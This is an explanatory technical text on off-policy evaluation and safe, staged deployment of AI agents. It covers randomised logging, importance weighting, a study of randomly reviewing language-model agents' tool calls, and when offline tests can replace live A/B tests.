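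If the plant's software intervenes at random with a probability e(h) that depends only on the recorded history h, no unrecorded factor can influence the choice. Sequential ignorability therefore holds by design, and the propensity is exactly e(h). *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) relies on the same argument for systems that recommend music or films.

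In the earlier example, operators could hear how severe an alarm was but did not record it, and the success rates in the log ranked the two actions in the wrong order. If they had instead flipped a fair coin to choose the action for each of the 1,000 alarms, they would have intervened in about 250 severe and 250 mild ones. About 150 of the severe and 237.5 of the mild interventions would have succeeded, an overall rate of 0.775. The rate for holding would have been 0.65. Both rates are the true values, even though the log does not record severity.

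Deciding by coin flip makes no use of what the operators know, so it would succeed in about 712 of 1,000 alarms, compared with the operators' 735. Flipping the coin for only one alarm in ten would reduce this loss. Over 10,000 alarms, it would lose about 22 successes, and the estimated advantage of intervening, 0.125, would have a standard error of 0.028. The log has to mark the alarms decided by coin flip, because the operators' hidden knowledge still influences the rest.

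Randomisation prevents confounding only for the choice it controls. If operators can override the coin flip after hearing the valve, the log still gives a valid estimate of the effect of assigning an intervention, but the effect of carrying one out is confounded again.

### Randomising only among acceptable actions

Engineers would not let a coin choose an action that they consider dangerous. They can first list the approved actions for each recorded situation, then randomise within the list. If μ₀ is the existing controller, which takes only approved actions, and K is the number of approved actions in state s, the simplest rule is

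μ(a | s) = (1 − ε) μ₀(a | s) + ε/K

Every approved action then has a propensity of at least ε/K, so no single-decision weight can exceed K/ε. With two approved actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is 20.

This mixture is often not the best use of a limited amount of randomness. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) gives an example with three actions, which the existing policy takes with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The safety rule requires each action to keep at least 80% of its existing probability. The most even mixture of this kind that the rule allows is 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. But the probabilities 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48 also satisfy the rule, and they lower the largest possible weight from 4.9 to 3.8.

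The log still has no evidence about actions outside the list. On long tasks it is missing more, because it also lacks everything that would have followed an unapproved action. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance of taking such an action at each decision. Over ten decisions, it does so at least once in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of its episodes. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the log can narrow the candidate's value only to a range about 0.40 wide, however many episodes it contains.

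### Randomly reviewing an agent's tool calls

It may be easier to randomise whether a language-model agent's work is checked than to randomise the work itself. Sawarni and colleagues did this in τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to look up, change or cancel orders. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, the software froze the proposal and flipped a fair coin to decide whether the call ran directly or a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. This is a micro-randomised design, which mobile-health researchers use to study interventions they repeat many times with the same person.

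Sawarni and colleagues define three effects of review on whether the task ends in success:

- the effect of reviewing one call when the coin continues to decide about later calls
- the effect of reviewing one call when no later call gets a review
- the gain from following a whole policy, such as reviewing every cancellation, compared with never reviewing

The two-decision plant shows how these differ. If a fair coin decides each intervention, intervening at the first decision raises the chance of success from 0.775 to 0.90, an effect of 0.125. If nobody intervenes at the second decision, the effect of the first intervention is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Always intervening gains 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 over never intervening, which is less than twice 0.15 because the second intervention adds less when there has already been a first.

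The first effect is the easiest to estimate. Let A be 1 if a call had a review and 0 if not, Y the final outcome and m̂(h, A) a learned prediction of Y. Each decision contributes

m̂(h, 1) − m̂(h, 0) + A × (Y − m̂(h, 1))/e − (1 − A) × (Y − m̂(h, 0))/(1 − e)

This is a doubly robust estimate, and it is unbiased because the propensity, e = ½, is known. The formula uses only one coin flip, so the weight is at most 2, even in a long conversation.

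For the other two effects, the evaluator would have to weight whole sequences of coin flips. A fixed review policy matches ten flips in only one of 1,024 episodes, so a log of 2,280 episodes would contain about two matches. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a structural nested mean model, which assumes that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as the proposed tool and any earlier errors. For the retail benchmark, they used 24 inputs, with separate weights for four stages of the conversation.

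They fit the weights with a method called g-estimation, which works backwards from the end of the episode. For each decision, it adjusts the final outcome for later reviews that differ from what the policy would have done. It then looks for the weights that leave no relationship between the current coin flip and the outcome, once the effect of the current review has also been removed. The policy's value is

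V(π) = E[ Y + Σ (π(hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(hₜ) ]

where π(h) is 1 if the policy would review the call, and b(h) is the effect of a review when the policy makes all later choices.

In the plant, the average success rate is 0.8375 when the coin decides. To evaluate always intervening, the evaluator adds the effect of each missing intervention. The first intervention raises the success rate by 0.10 when a second follows, and half the episodes lack it, so supplying it adds 0.05. The second raises the rate by 0.10 after an intervention and 0.15 after a hold, or 0.125 on average. Half the episodes lack it, so supplying it adds 0.0625. The total is 0.95, which is the correct value.

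The retail log had 2,280 trajectories from an agent based on GPT-5 nano, ten for each of 228 tasks. From this log, Sawarni and colleagues estimated the gains of nine policies, each of which reviewed every call of one kind. They then ran each policy for 456 episodes to estimate its gain directly. Both methods estimated positive gains for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the predicted 95% interval for eight of them.

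Few tests compare sequential estimates with real runs of language-model agents, but this one is not very strict. If about half the tasks succeeded and the never-review policy also had 456 runs, each directly measured gain would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, too large to reveal small errors in the model. The predicted intervals are reliable only if the weighted-sum assumption holds, and Sawarni and colleagues chose the features by hand. A policy that combined several features of the conversation would test that assumption more strictly than these nine policies did.

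The same approach can show where reviews are most useful. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing calls related to time and calculations had an estimated effect of 1.8 score points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, the estimate for calls to one tool that constructs timestamps was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the analysis covered 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if reviews never made a difference. Sawarni and colleagues recommend a separate trial for any tool that looks promising.

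They also note that their agents were relatively small and that these benchmarks may be too easy for frontier models. The customers and shops were simulated, so unreviewed mistakes harmed nobody. They randomised only the reviews, so we cannot tell from the log how well a different agent would do or whether another tool call would have been better.

### Choosing the probabilities

A fair coin is rarely the most informative choice when the team already knows the candidate. For one decision in one situation, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, ordinary importance sampling has a variance of

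(1/n) × [ Σ π(a)² p(a)/μ(a) − J² ]

where p(a) is the chance of success after action a and J is the candidate's value. Douglas and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when μ(a) is proportional to π(a)√p(a). If interventions succeed 90% of the time and holds 77.5%, the best log for a candidate that intervenes with probability 0.8 comes from a policy that intervenes with probability 0.81.

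If the team knows the candidate but not the success rates, running the candidate itself protects best against the worst case. If it knows neither, giving every action equal probability does. If it expects to evaluate several candidates, it should replace π(a) with the square root of the average of π(a)² across them. For two equally likely candidates that intervene with probability 0.8 and 0.2, the logging system would then intervene roughly half the time.

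Choosing carefully which actions to log can save a lot of data. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible actions and a candidate that chose among the ten best. A log that covered only the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards gave estimates as accurate with 1,000 observations as a uniform log did with 100,000. However, such a log has no evidence about actions wrongly ranked below the top ten.

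The formula also depends on how the team scores outcomes. If a success scores 0 and a failure scores −1, the best intervention probability in the example falls from 0.81 to 0.73, because ordinary importance sampling is sensitive to the size of the reward. Doubly robust estimators reduce this sensitivity, but Douglas and colleagues leave them to future work.

For sequences of decisions, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, use a rule that works backwards from the last decision:

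μ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × √( σ²(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) M(s′)² )

Here σ² is the variance of the immediate reward, T is the transition probability, and M(s′) is the sum of the right-hand side over all actions in the next state. The rule collects more data on actions with noisy rewards and on actions that lead to noisy states. In the two-decision plant, it gives an intervention probability of 0.72 at the first decision, then 0.71 after an intervention and 0.76 after a hold. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error would be about 0.0086, compared with 0.0091 for a live trial. Collecting the most precise log is therefore almost the same as running a live trial of the candidate, which the plant's owners wanted to avoid.

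Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the logging policy that gives the lowest-variance estimate while keeping expected cost within a limit. They prove that this estimate is unbiased and has lower variance than one obtained by running the candidate. They also report that no earlier method in their experiments both reduced variance substantially and stayed within the limit. But their limit is the candidate's own expected cost, and owners who doubt the candidate would want a stricter one. If cost is the number of interventions, for example, the limit in the two-decision plant is 1.6 per episode, four times the present controller's 0.4.

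Mukherjee and colleagues instead compare the cost with that of a trusted default policy. Their algorithm keeps a running safety budget, based on cautious estimates of how the logging policies have performed so far. It collects informative data while the budget is positive, then returns to the default policy until the budget recovers. They prove that in some environments no algorithm can collect data efficiently within such a limit, even if it knows how noisy the rewards are. Where this is possible, the gap between their algorithm's error and that of an ideal safe policy shrinks faster than one over the number of samples. The theory assumes that the team knows the transition probabilities.

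In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) found that, for single decisions, a looser constraint made evaluation more efficient. All three methods limit expected or cumulative cost. A logging policy could stay within those limits and still occasionally take a catastrophic action, so the system also needs the list of approved actions.

### A logging budget for the plant

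Suppose the plant's episodes have ten decisions, and the team wants a log with an effective sample size of 100 for the candidate that intervenes with probability 0.8. If the logging policy intervenes with probability q, the mean squared weight per decision is 0.64/q + 0.04/(1 − q). Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers it from 3.25 to 1.36. Over ten decisions, this reduces the number of episodes the team needs to log by a factor of (3.25/1.36)¹⁰, or about 6,000.

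| Logging probability | Mean squared weight over ten decisions | Episodes needed | Extra interventions in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (present controller) | 131,000 | 13 million | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2,540 | 254,000 | 254,000 |
| 0.5 | 21.6 | 2,160 | 6,500 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 470 | 1,900 |
| 0.8 (live trial) | 1 | 100 | 600 |

The log becomes feasible at q = 0.5, but for a single candidate it requires about 11 times as many extra interventions as a live trial. However, it exposes each episode to an average of five interventions instead of eight, and the team can reuse it for other candidates. If a live trial of each new candidate would need 600 extra interventions, trials of about 11 candidates would need as many in total as the log, provided that the log suits the other candidates as well as the first.

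A safety budget limits the average loss, so the lost production can be spread over time. Suppose an episode without interventions yields 20 hours of production, and each intervention loses one hour. The present controller averages 18 hours and the q = 0.5 policy averages 15. If the owners accept an average loss of 5%, to 17.1 hours, the team can randomise 30% of the episodes. It would then need to run about 7,200 episodes to collect the 2,160 randomised ones.

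The team needs far fewer episodes and extra interventions if it randomises fewer decisions. If the new agent differs from the controller at only two of the ten decisions, only those two contribute to the weight. With q = 0.5 at both, the mean squared weight is 1.36², or 1.85. The log then needs 185 episodes and about 111 extra interventions, slightly fewer than the 120 in a live trial.

These figures leave out the harm each intervention might do. In the two-decision plant, intervening with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2 would raise the success rate from 0.758 to 0.838, but it would also raise the number of double interventions in 1,000 episodes from 40 to 250. If one in 1,000 double interventions bursts a pipe, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one burst while collecting the log rises from 4% to 22%. If no pipe bursts, the evaluator can rule out burst rates above 1.2%, compared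 with 7.2% at the lower intervention probability. The engineers could avoid the added risk by forbidding a second intervention after a first, but the log would then contain no evidence about 64% of the candidate's episodes.

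## When is an estimate too unreliable to justify deployment?

No single statistic can show whether an estimate is good enough to act on. The faulty-pump log had an excellent effective sample size but contained no evidence about the one action that mattered. An evaluator should therefore run several checks, starting with those for problems that more data of the same kind can't fix.

### Seven checks, in order

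| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the log cover the candidate's actions and the situations they lead to? | Restrict the candidate to covered actions or collect randomised data on the others. Otherwise refuse. |
| Would the ranking survive any plausible hidden confounder? | Record the missing factor or randomise the choice. A longer log of the same kind won't help. |
| Is the effective sample size large enough for the difference at stake? | Collect more episodes, or move the candidate closer to the logging policy. |
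| Do estimators with different weaknesses agree? | Find the episodes that cause the disagreement, and wait until it has an explanation. |
| Does the method recover the known value of a past policy? | Discard its estimate for the candidate too. |
| Is the lower bound above the current policy's value? | Keep the current policy and collect more data, or run a small live trial if a bad result would be tolerable. |
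| Is the worst credible harm acceptable? | Add a limit that prevents it. Otherwise refuse. |

Coverage is harder to check for situations than for actions. For each logged decision, an evaluator can note what the candidate would do and search for similar cases where the logging policy did the same. But this search checks only the candidate's first departure from the log. Several departures in a row could lead to new situations, and engineers have to judge what those might be.

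If software made the logged choices at random and recorded the probabilities, hidden confounding is not a concern. If people made the choices, the evaluator can work out how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to influence them for the ranking to fail, then compare that with the influence of a recorded cause. For example, if the recorded pressure changes the operators' odds of intervening by a factor of 3, an unrecorded cause of similar strength is plausible. A ranking that fails when an unrecorded cause changes those odds by a factor of only 1.65 is then too fragile to use.

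The effective sample size that an evaluator needs depends on the candidate's lead over the current policy. For a success rate V and a lead of Δ, a one-sided 95% test has an 80% chance of recognising the improvement when

n_eff ≈ 6.2 × V(1 − V)/Δ²

This calculation treats the current policy's value as known. The new plant agent has a success rate of 0.908 and a lead of 0.15 over the current policy, so its evaluation needs an effective sample size of about 23, and the log provides 95. A candidate with a success rate of 0.788 would have a lead of 0.03 and need about 1,150.

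The evaluator should compare estimators that can fail for different reasons. Fitted Q evaluation and a doubly robust estimator may share the same value model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fitted Q evaluation and self-normalised importance sampling. If two estimates differ by more than the candidate's lead, the ranking is uncertain, and averaging them or choosing the more favourable one doesn't resolve it.

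If a past policy was easier to evaluate than the candidate, as the plant's older controller is, estimating its performance accurately is weak evidence that the candidate's estimate is reliable. A failure is more informative because the candidate's estimate comes from the same log and method.

Radi and colleagues apply the lower bound in repeated rounds. In each round, the team deploys the candidate if its lower bound is above the current policy's value, and otherwise requests another batch of data from the current policy. They add that the decision may also depend on the cost of collecting more data and how much risk the owners will accept. The owners should choose the type of bound before they see the results. For the plant agent, a doubly robust estimate passes with a normal approximation but fails with the stricter empirical Bernstein bound.

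A log usually contains too few episodes to rule out a rare disaster, so evidence about worst-case harm has to come mostly from engineering.

### The plant-alarm agent

Suppose the plant's software randomised its choices and logged their probabilities correctly, and nobody overrode those choices. The new agent passes the checks on coverage, confounding and effective sample size. It also passes the lower-bound check if the owners accept a normal approximation. But it fails the check on worst-case harm, because it would intervene twice in 64% of its episodes, and the log is compatible with a burst pipe in up to 7.2% of those.

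The owners can limit the candidate to one intervention per episode. It would then intervene once in 96% of episodes and not at all in the other 4%, so its success rate would be 0.96 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.844.

| | Present controller | New agent | Narrowed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.758 | 0.908 | 0.844 |
| Double interventions per 1,000 episodes | 40 | 640 | 0 |
| Effective sample size of the log | 1,000 | 95 | 240 |

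The narrowed agent keeps more than half of the new agent's improvement and is easier to evaluate. Its 95% lower bound, using self-normalised importance sampling and a normal approximation, is about 0.81.

It still doesn't pass the harm check on the log alone. If no pipe burst in the log's 320 episodes with a single intervention, the owners can rule out burst rates above 0.93%, but a rate just below that would mean about 90 bursts in 10,000 episodes. They would need other evidence that a single intervention is safe, or a separate device that limits how fast the pipe can cool. The device should act only in extreme cases, so that ordinary interventions keep the effect they had in the log.

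### A 50-step agent with a new tool

Now suppose another agent at the plant traces faults in 50 steps. Its new version can restart pumps, which the logged version could not. If it restarts a pump with probability 0.05 at each step, 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of its episodes will include at least one restart. With returns between 0 and 1, the log only narrows the agent's value to a range about 0.92 wide. The agent fails the coverage check, and passing the later checks would not make up for that. A simulator trained on the same log could still give a precise-looking estimate, but its predictions of what happens after a restart would not be based on logged data.

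The evaluator can start with a version that has no restart tool. Suppose the log records the probability of each tool choice, and the candidate's probabilities are equally often 20% higher and 20% lower than the logged ones. The mean squared weight over 50 steps is then 1.04⁵⁰, or about 7.1, so 10,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of about 1,400. This calculation treats every call to the same tool as the same action, so it is valid only if the differences between those calls don't matter.

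Reweighting the agent's full text would not work because the text is too long. Landesberg and Narayan simulated target coverage, the share of logged responses that look typical of the candidate, at different response lengths. For medium and large differences between the models, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, even with exact probabilities. An agent that writes 50 tokens in each of 50 steps produces 2,500 tokens.

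A good estimate for the version without the restart tool doesn't measure the effects of restarts. To measure them, engineers could approve restarts only for spare pumps and randomize whether the software offers the tool when a spare pump has a fault. The owners should not deploy the full agent until they have logs from this trial.

### Why published thresholds do not transfer

Landesberg and Narayan suggest default cut-offs for judging whether an estimate is reliable enough, including a target coverage of at least 70% and an effective sample size of at least 30% of the log. They set these defaults for about 5,000 responses and a smallest difference of interest of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For high-stakes decisions, they advise stricter cut-offs, or new ones based on the difference the evaluator needs to detect.

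The cut-off for coverage depends heavily on the size of the log. In the lower limit on the standard error, coverage β and the number of responses n appear only as the product βn, which is 0.70 × 5,000 = 3,500 at the default. If everything else stays the same, a log of 50,000 responses gives the same precision with only 7% coverage, while a log of 1,000 responses can't reach it even with full coverage.

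The cut-off for effective sample size gives the wrong answer in both plant examples. The two-decision log fails with an effective sample size of 9.5%, although it is large enough to show that the new agent succeeds more often than the controller. The faulty-pump log passes at 90%, although it contains no evidence about the candidate's most dangerous action.

The same difference can also matter more in one application than in another. A drop of 0.02 in average quality may be barely noticeable in a chat service, but in the plant a 0.02 difference means 20 more shutdowns per 1,000 alarms.

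### When can offline tests replace live ones?

A team that has changed its product many times can check its offline methods by comparing, for each past change, the improvement in the offline test with the improvement users later experienced. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when these comparisons justify releasing a new change without a live test.

Schultzberg works at the music-streaming company Spotify and studies products built on language models. In the analysis's offline tests, the new version responds to a fixed set of tasks, and another language model often grades the results. These tests do not reweight logs. The live tests are A/B tests, which give the new version to a random group of users and compare them with users of the old one. Schultzberg notes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a shorter account of the same work, that offline tests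 take hours, while A/B tests often take days or weeks.

Schultzberg argues that a grader used for release decisions should be validated by checking whether changes with larger offline gains also have larger live gains, not by the usual test of whether it agrees with people about individual answers. A score can account for the whole effect of every past change and still not predict the effect of the next one, because the relationship between the score and the live outcome may vary in size and direction from change to change.

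The analysis uses a simple model with strong assumptions:

- The new change belongs to the same class as the past ones, with the same link between offline and live gains.
- The errors in the two measurements average zero, have known variances and are unrelated to each other.
- Across changes, the true offline and live gains follow a bivariate normal distribution.
- The grader is equally accurate for the old and new versions.

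Noise can make a strong link between offline and live gains look weak. In an invented example of a customer-support agent, true offline gains explain 60% of the variation in true live gains. The true offline gains have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. The true live gains have a variance of 0.09, and the limited size of each A/B test adds another 0.09, so only 50% is real. A team that ignored the noise would therefore estimate that offline gains explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24% of the variation in live gains. The team could recover the 60% by subtracting the known error variances from the observed variances.

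Even with a 60% link between offline and live results, offline estimates can replace few A/B tests. If a team accepts at most a 10% chance that a released change fails to help, it can release changes with an offline gain of at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those with an offline loss of at least 3.02 points. About 80% of changes are between these limits and still need an A/B test.

The rule can fail when its assumptions are wrong. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden second group with a weaker link, and 26% of the released changes failed to help, well above the guaranteed maximum of 10%. A biased grader can also reverse a result. If it is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, a true gain of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more tasks would make this estimate more precise without correcting the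 bias.

A team that uses the rule also stops measuring live results for the changes it releases directly, so it loses the data that could show the rule has stopped working. Schultzberg simulated a point after which large offline gains no longer brought matching live gains, and the share of released changes that failed to help rose to 31%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Also sending a random 40% of would-be releases to a live test raised the detection rate to 96%.

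Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from 183 headline experiments by the website Upworthy. A language model scored how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live outcome was the click rate. After correction for noise, the offline gains explained only 2.3% of the variation in live gains. The rule would have required an offline gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a live test. A grader built to predict clicks might have done better.

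### From consumer products to critical systems

Several parts of this analysis apply equally to a plant or a hospital. An offline method needs a record of correct predictions for similar changes, noise can make a useful method look poor, and random live checks must continue after the method is in use.

The history of past changes is much harder to obtain. A plant that replaced its controller every two years would need two centuries to collect 100 changes, half the number used in the support-agent example. In simulations with 100 past changes and a target of 5%, the fitted rule exceeded its target for 20% of the simulated histories.

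Consumer companies can also undo most mistakes. Spotify reverses 42% of its experiments after its monitoring detects that something has become worse, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026). The figure comes from a page promoting the company's testing software, but it suggests that changes often do harm even when a team thinks they are worth testing. Reversal works if the harm appears quickly in the measurements and ends when the change does, but restoring an old controller would not repair a pipe that the new one had burst.

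Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using offline tests to find the best candidates, then running an experiment to confirm that real users respond as predicted. It also argues that limiting risk matters more as systems become more complex. For a critical system, a favourable estimate should likewise lead to a cautious live test rather than a full release.

### What should follow a favourable estimate?

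The owners can give the agent control in stages, each of which answers questions that the previous one couldn't.

| Stage | What the team learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: the agent proposes actions, but the old controller acts | Whether the agent works with live readings, and how often it disagrees with the controller | What the agent's own actions would cause |
| Human approval: an operator accepts or rejects each proposal | What happens after accepted proposals | What would happen after rejected ones, and how the agent performs alone |
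| Limited release: the agent acts alone on a random share of alarms | Its average success rate under current conditions | Rare harms, and effects that appear only at full scale |

Shadow operation is safe because the agent controls nothing. It can reveal a missing sensor, a slow response or a kind of alarm that has become common since the log ended. But it has the same limit as replaying a log, because the agent and the present controller would choose different actions at the first decision in 68% of episodes. Even a year of shadow operation would therefore not show whether the agent's interventions work.

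Human approval lets some of the agent's actions take effect, but it can bring back hidden confounding. If operators who can hear the valve accept mostly the proposals in severe alarms, the accepted interventions will succeed less often than interventions in general would. The team can avoid this bias by carrying out a random half of the accepted proposals and comparing outcomes between the two halves, though the result applies only to the kind of proposal that operators accept. Operators may also start approving proposals out of habit, so the team should record how often they reject one and why.

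In a limited release, the team can assign alarms at random to the agent or the old controller and measure the agent's success rate directly, without importance weights or a value model. Random assignment doesn't remove interference between units that share a relief line, so the team should assign those units as a group.

The owners should set the stopping rules before the release begins. For the narrowed plant agent, they might allow 200 episodes and stop at the 42nd failure. If the agent's true success rate is 0.844, as estimated, the rule would stop it by mistake about 3% of the time. If the agent is no better than the current controller, the rule would stop it about 87% of the time.

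A separate rule should stop the agent at the first burst, or at a warning sign such as a pipe that cools too fast. Warning signs are more common than bursts, so they can reveal a problem sooner. The release would add little evidence about bursts. The agent would make about 192 single interventions in 200 episodes, and if none caused a burst, the highest burst rate the owners couldn't rule out would fall only from 0.93% to 0.58%. They should therefore keep using the device that limits cooling after the full release.
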